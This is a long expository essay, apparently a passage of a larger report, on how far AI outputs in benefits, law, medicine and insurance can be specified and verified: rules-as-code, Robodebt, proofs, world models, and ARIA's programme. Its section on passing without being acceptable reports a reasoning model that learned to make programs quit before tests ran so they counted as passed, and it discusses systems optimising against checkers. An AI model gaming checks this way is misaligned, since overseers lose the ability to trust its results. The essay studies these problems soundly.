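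Merigoux and colleagues also encoded all the rules for calculating French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The program came to about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. It agreed with the government's online simulator on the team's test cases. But the simulator didn't cover children in the custody of social services, so the team read its published source code and found a mistake. The official code lacked the exemption from the benefit's income cap for families with one child in France's overseas territories. The test cases had not revealed the mistake, and the code's maintainers corrected it.

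A small study tested whether the layout lets lawyers catch errors, as it is meant to. The researchers showed 18 French law students, none of whom could program, the code for the first part of section 121, in which they had reversed an inequality. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of those seven spotted the mistake, and the other five were willing to certify the incorrect code. The researchers still found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students didn't know US tax law.

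Merigoux (2022) reports the work needed for a larger case, French housing benefits. The law filled 106 pages, and the code ran to 7,000 lines. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing the code together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. The total was between one and a half and two months of one person's work, which is little work for a benefit that a government pays to many households. The French tax administration has since used Catala for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018.

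### Language models as drafters of benefit rules

Turning rules into code takes more work when each region has its own. In the US, the conditions for food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, vary by state. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments from 2024 and early 2025 on whether language models could help with the rules of seven states.

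The first experiment tested how well the models could state the rules. When the researchers asked who was eligible for a programme in a given state, the answers scored an average of 2.0 out of 5 for completeness. Answers about a single criterion, such as income, scored 3.1. The researchers concluded that the models could help with code, but that any policy with complex logic still required outside documents and human review. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old.

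Other tests give error rates for the code itself, although not for state benefits. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* reports that the programs OpenAI's o1 wrote for two kinds of health cover gave the right answer on 95% and 87% of test claims. Programs from other models were right on only 50–60% of claims for the first kind. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated four short test statements, and three of the translations ran without error but had the wrong meaning, though four statements are too few to give an error rate.

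Researchers usually grade such programs against an answer key written by someone who has read the same law. If the program and the key share a misreading, the error can go unnoticed, as it did at first with the airline's rule on cabin changes. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) instead used 10,901 annual statements in which Korean listed companies disclosed whether they were small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and procurement advantages.

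Korea changed the size limits in 2015. A company that was too big under the new limits but had qualified under the old ones kept its status until March 31, 2018. This provision appears only in the addenda to an amending decree, not in the main text of the statute. Including it in Bae's handwritten rule raised the share of disclosures the rule matched from 83–86% to 89–90%.

Some of the remaining tenth of the disclosures may be mistakes, since companies report their own status. Lawyers can also read the provision in two ways, because it is unclear whether companies that lost their status in 2018 were entitled to a further three-year grace period. In the 189 cases where the two readings give different results, the disclosures matched Bae's reading 130 times, so companies in similar positions had evidently understood the law differently.

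Bae also had four language models write the rules from different selections of the law. For three of the models, a better selection appeared to help less when the rules were checked against the disclosures than against Bae's own rule, partly because of how the comparison works. The measured accuracy of machine-written rules may therefore depend a good deal on who wrote the answers used to check them.

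### Robodebt

Records of past decisions show what people did, which may have been unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned too much to receive them. It compared the annual income in tax records with the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or bank statements, the system could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as the person's earnings in each two-week period.

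Suppose, with simplified rates, that a benefit pays $560 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reports no earnings and collects the full benefit. Then she finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in total. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, this is $1,000 a fortnight.

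| For each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due | $560 | $110 |
| Benefit paid | $560 | $560 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| Total debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the system sends her a demand for $5,850. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. It fails for people with casual or seasonal work, who are more likely than most to need benefits for part of a year.

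A checker that applied the scheme's own formula would pass this demand, because the annual income and the division are correct and the reduction follows the published rates. But Australian law based the benefit on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of that. In November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case, the government conceded that her averaged income could not establish a debt. The court later said the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people.

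A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way would be inconsistent with the legislation, but that the proposal presented to ministers did not explain this. The scheme also left people to disprove debts that were sometimes years old, when they no longer had their payslips. The Commission's 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions that would let people get a plain-language explanation and seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

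It would have been easy to write a better condition that required a recorded income for every fortnight in dispute and returned "undecided" if any were missing. Placing the code next to the statute, as in Catala, would also have put a division by 26 beside a provision about fortnightly income. However, lawyers had spotted that mismatch before the scheme began, and the officials responsible went ahead anyway.

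The government had no power to adopt the coded rule without changing the law, and checking that a decision agrees with the rule would not reveal this. A program can confirm that every rule cites a provision and has a named lawyer's approval, but not that the lawyer was right or that anyone would have listened if the lawyer had objected.

### Discretion

Even a lawful rule can be applied too rigidly. In the 1960s the UK government could make grants towards new equipment, but it decided not to fund items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it received no grant for them. In 1970 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, accepted the limit as a policy, provided that the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

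A program can test whether an item costs at least £25. But if it refused applications on that test alone, with nobody available to consider unusual cases, the policy would probably no longer meet the court's condition. The checker could return "undecided" whenever an applicant submits an argument the rules don't cover. Someone must then read the argument, so automation saves less work on these cases than on routine ones.

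A good deal of the procedure around such a decision is checkable. Suppose a benefit office notifies a man on March 3 that he must repay $1,800. He has 14 days to respond, and the office must decide within 60 days of the notice. On March 12 he uploads a letter from his doctor, and on March 20 the office decides against him. A program could apply three conditions:

- date(decision) ≥ date(notice) + 14
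- date(decision) ≤ date(notice) + 60
- every document received before the decision is in its list of evidence

The decision meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if the list includes the doctor's letter. But the office can't tell from the dates whether the notice reached him or went to an old address, or from the list whether anyone weighed what the doctor wrote. If an AI system drafts the decisions, it may routinely list every document. The third condition would then always hold, and the office would learn very little from checking it.

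The office may also have to give reasons. A program can confirm that the letter gives reasons and that the facts it cites are in the file. Suppose the man argued that illness had kept him from reporting a change in his income, and the office replies only that he reported it late. That is true and in the file, but it doesn't address his argument. A language model could probably flag the omission, but its judgment would be another output that might be wrong.

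Courts that review proportionality typically ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the person. Suppose an office wants to recover a man's debt by deducting $150 a month. A program can calculate how much he would have left after rent, and that deducting $50 a month would take three years instead of one. A person has to decide whether the faster recovery justifies the extra hardship, and two conscientious officials might disagree.

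German hospitals show how much can depend on this kind of judgment. A hospital must perform a minimum number of certain operations to remain entitled to offer them, but one that falls short can keep its entitlement unless the insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over the four years of decisions that Bae examined, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64%. A program that applied only the minimum would have denied entitlement to every site below it.

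### Evidence that informs policy

Many AI outputs in government do not decide individual cases. An official may use a language model to sort thousands of consultation responses by subject and then tell a minister what the public cares about. Nobody receives a decision they could appeal, but a wrong summary can redirect money or attention.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested this kind of work on 1,200 questions that members of parliament put to the UK prime minister between 1997 and 2008. GPT-4o assigned each question to one of 21 topics, as human coders had already done. Yorke compared eight reasonable configurations, including one that left out the worked examples, one that asked the model to reason step by step, and one that specified the historical period.

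The eight configurations looked almost interchangeable. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But they often disagreed about individual questions. Yorke's counts for the 1,199 questions with complete results divide as follows:

| Labels from the eight configurations | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, and the same as the human label | 717 | 59.8% |
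| All the same, but different from the human label | 191 | 15.9% |
| Mixed, with some matching the human label | 215 | 17.9% |
| Mixed, with none matching | 76 | 6.3% |

Nearly a quarter of the questions therefore got a label that depended on the configuration. Some of this variation is chance. When Yorke ran the default configuration five times, with the model at the setting meant to minimise randomness, two runs disagreed on an average of 2.8% of the questions, and 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. The other configurations differed from the default on 5.0–11.6% of the questions. The repeated runs took place about five months after the main experiment, so changes to the model in the meantime may explain part of the gap.

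A checker that only confirmed that each label was one of the 21 topics would have missed all of this. Keeping only the questions on which all eight configurations agree, much as ARc requires its three translations to agree, would help somewhat. On the 908 questions left, agreement with the human labels is 79.0%, compared with the default's 69.6%. However, all eight configurations use the same model and can share its mistakes. The filter also removes more questions on some subjects than on others, including half of those about public lands.

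The human labels are not always right either. In 2006 an MP asked for support for women facing domestic violence and mentioned a refuge that was short of money. The human coders and five configurations filed this under law and crime. The other three configurations chose social welfare, which seems just as reasonable.

Yorke also tried flagging labels for human review when their extracted probability was below 0.99. Under the default configuration, this rule flagged 36.0% of the labels, and the rest agreed with the human coders 83.6% of the time. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and agreement among the rest was 68.7%, hardly better than with no rule. This was probably because the program sometimes extracted the probability before the model had reached its final answer. An office that kept the same threshold when it switched to step-by-step reasoning would have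 lost almost all of its human review without any visible error.

The effect on the overall conclusions was smaller. The same five topics were the most common under every configuration, but their shares varied. Government operations ranged from 13.2% to 17.0% of the questions and international affairs from 12.6% to 16.0%, and international affairs came first in three configurations. The choice of configuration would therefore not change which topics a briefing listed as parliament's main concerns, but it could change which one a headline named as the biggest. The study covers one task and one ageing model, so the exact figures may not apply to newer systems.

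### What UK and EU rules require

Yorke then examined 37 official documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, to see what expectations they set for public bodies that rely on AI. Both the UK and EU documents call for testing before use, monitoring afterwards and human oversight where the stakes are high, but they mostly leave the organisations to set the numbers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the purpose, but it sets no general figure. The UK government's AI playbook calls for objective measures but doesn't prescribe any. The closest thing to a numerical standard is an example in a UK testing framework, in which reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If agreement with the human labels counted as acceptable, the default classifier would fall ten percentage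 points short. Dropping the disputed questions, while leaving every label unchanged, would reduce the shortfall to one point.

Similarly, for stability, the AI Act requires consistent performance, and a guide from six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. The provisions Yorke cites do not specify how often the answers must agree or what to do when they disagree.

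The organisation that has to meet the threshold may also make these choices. A public authority that builds a classifier on a purchased model may count as its provider under the AI Act, and providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance. It makes sense to let the organisation set the threshold, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting letters would be far too high for assessing disability claims. But a statement that a system "met its accuracy threshold" is then informative only if it also gives the threshold, the questions left out of the test and who chose them.

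The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Sorting parliamentary questions is probably not a listed use, so an office that uses a tool for it would still set its own standard after those dates.

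## Where does acceptable output become too hard to specify or verify?

The checks in medicine, lending, insurance and government had similar limits. For example, they could not settle questions that depended on a word like "reasonable", a fact nobody had recorded, or a result not yet known. More work on the rules helps with some of these problems but does little for others.

### Vague terms

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Looking up "vehicle" in a dictionary doesn't resolve these cases, because people never settled how the word applies to every object that might turn up. Philosophers call this open texture. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the case of a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal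 as a war memorial.

A checker needs a rule that settles all such cases in advance, and the usual remedy is to stipulate one. US tax regulations, for example, count two years of living in a home as 730 days. The park's managers could similarly define a vehicle as any motorized object weighing more than 50 kg.

| Object | Under the definition | What the managers probably want |
|---|---|---|
| A car | Banned | Banned |
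| An 8 kg motorised toy car | Allowed | Allowed |
| A 120 kg motorised wheelchair | Banned | Allowed |
| A racing bicycle at 45 km/h | Allowed | Banned, perhaps |
| The memorial truck | Banned | Unclear |

The check is now exact, but it tests only for motors and weight. This is often worthwhile, since visitors know what is allowed and two wardens will give the same answer. It is a mistake if the rule misclassifies many cases, or if whoever set it had no authority to do so, as with Robodebt's averaging of incomes. The managers can add exceptions for wheelchairs and ambulances, but not for cases they haven't thought of.

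*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes "harm" as vague because people disagree about whether someone in a borderline case has been harmed. A hospital could define harm as a 50% rise in creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A program can check for that rise, but a patient without it would count as unharmed even if they were too dizzy to leave the house.

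### Facts the checker cannot observe

Suppose the recorded facts are right in 98% of cases, the translation of the output into logic in 99%, and the coded rules in 99%. If the errors are independent, all three are right in about 96% of cases (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99). About 40 of every 1,000 decisions then involve at least one mistake, even if the solver makes no errors.

The assumption of independence makes little difference here. The figure would still be 96% if no two errors ever fell on the same case, and 98% if they overlapped as much as possible. The number of facts matters more. If a decision depends on ten facts and each is right 98% of the time, all ten are right in only 82% of cases, and allowing for errors in the translation and the rules lowers this to 80%.

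These figures are lower bounds on correct verdicts, because some mistakes don't change the verdict. For example, recording a patient's age as 62 instead of 63 won't affect a rule that checks whether the patient is an adult.

A doctor may notice that an entry in a chart looks odd, while a checker detects only the errors its rules cover. But doctors rely on the same records, and one who reads a wrong dose in the chart may well renew it. In that case, the checker adds only the errors in translation and rules.

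A second source can help catch errors in a record. If the clinic's chart and the pharmacy's record are each right 98% of the time and err independently, they disagree in about 4% of cases, which a person can review, and both are wrong in only 0.04%. But one system may have copied its entry from the other, in which case their errors are not independent. A second source also can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, and there may be no second source, as with the findings that the radiology verifier accepted without checking.

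### Computation

Rice's theorem, which people sometimes cite as proof that machines cannot check AI outputs, is about the behaviour of programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A draft prescription is only a finite list of values to put into a formula, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

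Missing values make constraints harder to check. If the constraints are linear and quantifier-free, the problem is still decidable, meaning that some method always ends with the right answer. Linear constraints only add variables and multiply them by fixed numbers, and quantifier-free constraints never state that something holds "for every" value. The method may be slow, because thirty unknown yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations. Solvers usually eliminate most of them quickly, but no known method is fast in every case.

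Constraints that multiply unknown whole numbers by each other are much harder to decide. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide every equation of this kind. Mathematicians searched for decades for three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42, and in 2019 two of them found a solution with 17 digits in each number. Anyone can check that solution by multiplication, but before 2019 a checker that had to determine whether one existed would have had to return "undecided". Business rules rarely contain such constraints, and if every unknown has a limited range, such as a number of children between 0 and 20, a program can in principle try every combination.

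It can also be hard to prove that no better option exists. Suppose a clinic must fill at least ten nursing shifts, at least four of them with senior nurses. A senior shift costs $300 and a junior one $200. An AI system proposes four senior and six junior shifts, for $2,400, and claims that this is the cheapest plan. With s senior and j junior shifts, the rules say that s + j ≥ 10 and s ≥ 4. Multiplying the first by 200 and the second by 100 and adding them gives

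300s + 200j ≥ 2,400

The left side is the cost, so no permitted plan is cheaper. The two multipliers, 200 and 100, serve as a certificate.

Suppose the system plans a round trip for a nurse who visits 20 patients. A checker can confirm that the trip takes under five hours by adding up the times of 21 journeys. To confirm that no other order is faster, it must rule out about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ alternatives. Good software can do this for 20 patients without trying each one, but nobody knows how to give a short, checkable proof that a route is the fastest for every problem of this type. An institution may therefore need much less checking if it asks for a plan that meets a set limit instead of the best possible plan.

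A condition that must hold for every possible input is hard to check for a similar reason. An application form with 40 yes-or-no questions can be filled in about 1.1 trillion ways, and a single free-text box makes the number practically unlimited. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a way around this for a small neural network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted Python code from the network, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. They could prove this because addition has an exact definition, but the only standard for a loan decision is the lender's policy, and a lender that had already written a complete policy in code would have little need for the network.

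### Passing without being acceptable

Suppose an insurer's AI system writes refusal letters. A checker requires each letter to cite a policy clause, give a reason and use short sentences. The insurer tries two versions of the system on 1,000 refusals and keeps the one whose letters pass more often.

| Version | Letters that pass | Acceptable letters among them | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
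| Explains the actual ground for each refusal | 850 | 820 | 3.5% |
| Cites the same broad exclusion every time | 990 | 300 | 69.7% |

The insurer keeps the second version. The checker is the same in both rows, and its designers may have honestly measured the 3.5% before anyone used the pass rate to choose a system. Dalrymple and colleagues link this problem to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when a capable system optimises against it.

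Training that rewards outputs for passing checks can have the same effect, even if nobody at the insurer intends it. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model being trained on programming tasks had learned to make a program quit before the tests ran, which the scoring counted as a success.

Even without training, repeated attempts can get a bad answer past a checker. If a question has no acceptable answer and each bad answer independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This would help explain why lenient checkers eventually passed an answer to every unanswerable question in the test of Amazon's service.

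In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argues that proofs are much harder to game than tests because a proof must cover all cases. (ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme on this subject.) A program that memorises the answers to ten tests will pass them, but it can't be proved to meet a specification that covers every input. However, a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this for every input, and a computer can prove it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

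A sufficient condition can't be gamed in this way. For example, the clinic could renew only a few very safe drugs for healthy young adults who have taken them for years without trouble. This would cover few renewals, and the clinic would have to be right that the condition is sufficient.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gets no reward for going further. But if the insurer also wants low costs, its system will still search for the cheapest letter that passes.

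### Disputed conditions

People can understand a condition and still disagree about whether it is the right one. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients. Ana has waited one year and would gain an estimated 15 years of life from a transplant. Ben has waited six years and would gain an estimated 8. Ana would get the kidney under a rule that maximises years of life, but Ben would get it under a rule that rewards waiting.

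A compromise might score each patient by adding the years gained to w times the years waited. Ana scores 15 + w and Ben scores 8 + 6w, so Ana gets the kidney if w is below 1.4 and Ben gets it if w is higher. A program can apply the formula exactly, but people who disagreed about the patients will now disagree about w. The conflict between fairness criteria in lending is similar.

The best argument for writing the rule down is that someone will make the decision with or without it. If each surgeon used a private value of w, patients in the same position would get different answers, and nobody could challenge the surgeon's choice. A published rule can still be wrong, but people can see it and argue for a different one.

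Specifications involve choices about acceptable risk, and the people affected need a way to make those choices. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, lists this as an open problem and calls for methods that let those people deliberate and that combine their preferences. Voting alone may not settle the choice. Suppose a hospital must adopt one of three rules, and a third of voters rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whichever rule the hospital adopts, two-thirds of voters would prefer a particular alternative.

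### Conditions on outcomes

"The drug will not harm the patient" is a claim about what happens after she takes it, so a checker can test it only with a model of what the drug does. Dalrymple and colleagues propose making that model explicit in an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. The table applies them to a patient whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) is 128.

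| Part | What it provides | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how outputs affect the world | The drug lowers pressure by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 and a bell-shaped spread |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of the effects that people accept | The chance that her pressure falls below 90 is at most 1% |
| Verifier | Evidence that the output meets the specification, given the model | The chance is 0.06%, so the prescription passes |

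The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Either way, it depends on the world model being accurate. If the model omits an interaction that deepens the average fall by 20 points, the real probability of a violation is about 23%, even if the verifier's calculation contains no errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Specifications run from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. The clinic's renewal rules would be around level 3, which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties. World models range from opaque simulators, through models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

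People are hard to predict, so the paper suggests that the model list actions they might take and the verifier check each one. Suppose some patients take a double dose by mistake, and this doubles both the average fall and its spread. The chance of falling below 90 is then about 19%, so the drug fails the specification even if such mistakes are rare. This makes the guarantee cover more situations, but many useful drugs would no longer pass.

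The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model. One reply is that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1% and one step a day, this bound falls to 69% after a year, which is much weaker than what most people mean by a guarantee. Another reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is probably the best argument for the approach in medicine.

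### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a checker can conclude when it doesn't know which model of the world is right. They assume that one of several candidate theories is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of danger may understate it if the correct theory is in the minority. The highest estimate can't understate the danger, but it may come from a far-fetched theory. They propose using the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

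A theory's plausibility here is its posterior probability, which combines how likely it seemed at the start with how well it fits the data collected since.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe for nearly everyone | 70% | 0.1% |
| It is risky for people with weak kidneys, like this patient | 25% | 2% |
| It is dangerous with a gene variant that she may have | 5% | 30% |

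The weighted average is about 2.1%. The paper's main bound instead keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The bound is then the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. With α = 0.1, the last theory would need a probability of at least 10%, so it drops out and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.04, it stays and the bound is 30%.

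The confidence the clinic wants limits its choice of α. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability. If all three theories started equally probable and the clinic wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017. The clinic then has to keep the gene theory and act as though the chance of harm could be 30%. The proof doesn't cover the case where none of the three theories is true.

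An experiment tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. A player has up to 25 pulls and learns about the arms from the payouts. With a very small α, the safeguard blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few pulls and the machine often exploded. With intermediate values, the safeguard did about as well as one that used the weighted average. The experiment started with 1,024 equally probable theories, so 95% confidence would require an α below about 0.00005, which is presumably in the range where the safeguard blocks nearly everything.

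The experiment also shows that a limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%.

The open problems the paper lists include how to calculate the probabilities fast enough and how to stop a system from finding loopholes in the risk estimate, which would be a form of the gaming described above. The records can also be misleading. "The drug harms few people" and "few people report harm from the drug" predict the same data as long as every harm is reported. If patients with side effects start to drop out of contact, the data will favour the second theory, and a checker that has confused it with the first will become too confident that the drug harms few people.

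### Tests on declared scenarios

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes simulating decisions instead of proving properties of them. An institution declares a set of scenarios and runs a decision rule through them many times. The rule is admissible if it breaks a stated constraint in at most a set share of runs and its average loss in the worst runs stays below a limit. Like an error rate, this condition applies to many cases together.

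Duffey's example compares a bold rule with a cautious one over 20 steps. Conditions start normal and have a 2% chance at each step of permanently turning bad. The bold rule earns 1.2 points per normal step and the cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 points per bad step, and the bold rule loses another 10 when conditions turn bad. A run violates the constraint if its total is −40 or lower. In 200,000 simulated runs of each rule, the bold rule violated the constraint 7.8% of the time and the cautious rule 2.0%. A 5% limit on violations would admit only the cautious rule.

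Duffey presents this as a case where average performance hides a difference in risk. But the cautious rule also had the slightly higher average, 8.87 points against 8.75, so someone who looked only at averages would have chosen it too. The 2.0% also depends on counting a total of exactly −40 as a violation. That is the cautious rule's worst possible total, which occurs when conditions turn bad at the first step. If the constraint counted only totals below −40, the rule would never violate it.

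The choice of scenarios matters even more. If the chance of conditions turning bad were 6% per step instead of 2%, the cautious rule would violate the constraint in 6% of runs and fail to meet the same limit. Duffey accepts that every result depends on the declared scenarios, and treats the limits as institutional decisions without claiming they are objectively correct. A hospital that used the method would at least have to publish its scenarios and limits.

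### The critics of formal guarantees

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no proof about a model guarantees anything about the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal tools to show that the lander's software would not fail because of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

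Dickson thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. The leading cell simulation of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a model would also be missing. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Another critic, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers modeling the biology far out of reach. The speaker welcomes verified software tools but doesn't accept them as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

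Steve Omohundro, who works on provably safe systems and co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied in the discussion under Dickson's post. He agrees with most of the specific points, but argues that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. He also expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce. Another commenter accused Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than anyone had made. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless might require simulating a body, but Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain listed pathogens.

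A third commenter accepted that engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but asked how anyone would specify that the program breaks nothing in other systems. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown fault in a distant database server. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe everything that could go wrong in every system the program might reach.

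Both sides could accept the list of pathogens, which is an explicit rule like the clinic's list of drugs. They disagree about open-ended conditions such as "causes no harm", where Dickson has the stronger argument, at least if the aim is certainty. He objects less to rough estimates, which medicine already relies on. A reliable statement that a drug harms fewer than one patient in 1,000 would be useful to a clinic, even without proof.

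### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far may be ARIA's programme in Britain, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, the original plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

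In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the plan that would have developed specialised AI systems, because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the same abilities soon. It moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann, who has taken over as director while Dalrymple stays on as an adviser, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

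ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists a budget of £59 million, including £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. Possible later uses still include energy grids, supply chains and clinical trial design. One team has built mathematical models of how drugs reach pharmacies and hospitals.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that the critics were right about modelling the world. But the programme has moved towards problems where people can state exactly what they want, such as making software that never leaks a key. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to examine.

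## What can be done where no exact check exists?

A research programme can move to problems with exact answers, but a hospital or benefit office has to handle whatever cases arrive. When nobody can write an exact condition for an output, the institution has four main substitutes, which offer different kinds of assurance.

| Substitute | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Every yes or no comes with a certificate that a checker has accepted | Who decides the remaining cases |
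| A rubric and a language-model judge | An error rate, measured against experts | Whether the rate holds once developers train systems against the judge |
| Conformal methods | The right answer is among those returned in, say, 90% of similar cases | Which cases make up the other 10% |
| Human review | A rate of caught errors, if the institution measures it | Whether reviewers follow the system's mistakes |

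### No certificate, no answer

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a rule for high-stakes questions. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "undetermined" and give a reason.

The paper's example is a fictional energy minister accused of leasing oil reserves for bribes. An AI assistant scores the evidence against him from 0 to 1, and the responsible institution has decided that a score of 0.7 is enough to assert the charge. The assistant must calculate a range that is certain to contain the score.

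| Public record | Range | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports and leaked documents | 0.42 to 0.81 | Undetermined |
| A congressional report finds that he took payments | 0.76 to 0.84 | Asserted |
| Instead, the report and later court proceedings clear him | 0.12 to 0.29 | Denied |

The first range includes 0.7, so the assistant is not allowed to answer either way. An ordinary chatbot with a single estimate of 0.73 would probably have told users that the minister was likely corrupt. In the second case, the certificate contains the range and the sources behind it, with their dates and origins, so a critic can repeat the check.

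An "undetermined" answer must include one of four reasons: the evidence is too weak, the case is out of scope or its sources are unverifiable, the range includes the threshold, or the system ran out of time. The reason matters because a clinic can order a missing blood test, but the test would waste the patient's time if the program only needed another minute to run.

The certificate in the second row shows that the score exceeded 0.7 under the declared rules but, as Jülich acknowledges, it doesn't show that the minister is corrupt. People still have to choose the threshold, and a model produces the score from some documents. When the question is vague, the certificate can't be more trustworthy than the score.

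### Why a certified system can't always answer

Suppose an insurer wants a system that answers "Is this treatment medically necessary?" with yes or no for every request and provides a certificate with each answer. It also wants a checker that accepts only certificates that prove the answer right. Together, the two programs would be a procedure for deciding medical necessity for every request in the system's scope, since anyone could run the system on a request and then run the checker on the certificate.

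This is Jülich's lemma, which the paper calls elementary. Both "yes" and "no" answers need certificates, because if only "yes" needed one, a system could meet the requirement by answering "no" to everyone.

The lemma is most useful in its contrapositive form. Nobody has a procedure that decides medical necessity for every request, so a system that always answers must sometimes answer without a valid certificate. The insurer must therefore drop the certificate requirement, stop promising to answer every request, or narrow the system's scope. If it keeps the certificates and the scope, the system will sometimes have to return "undecided", however well it is tuned.

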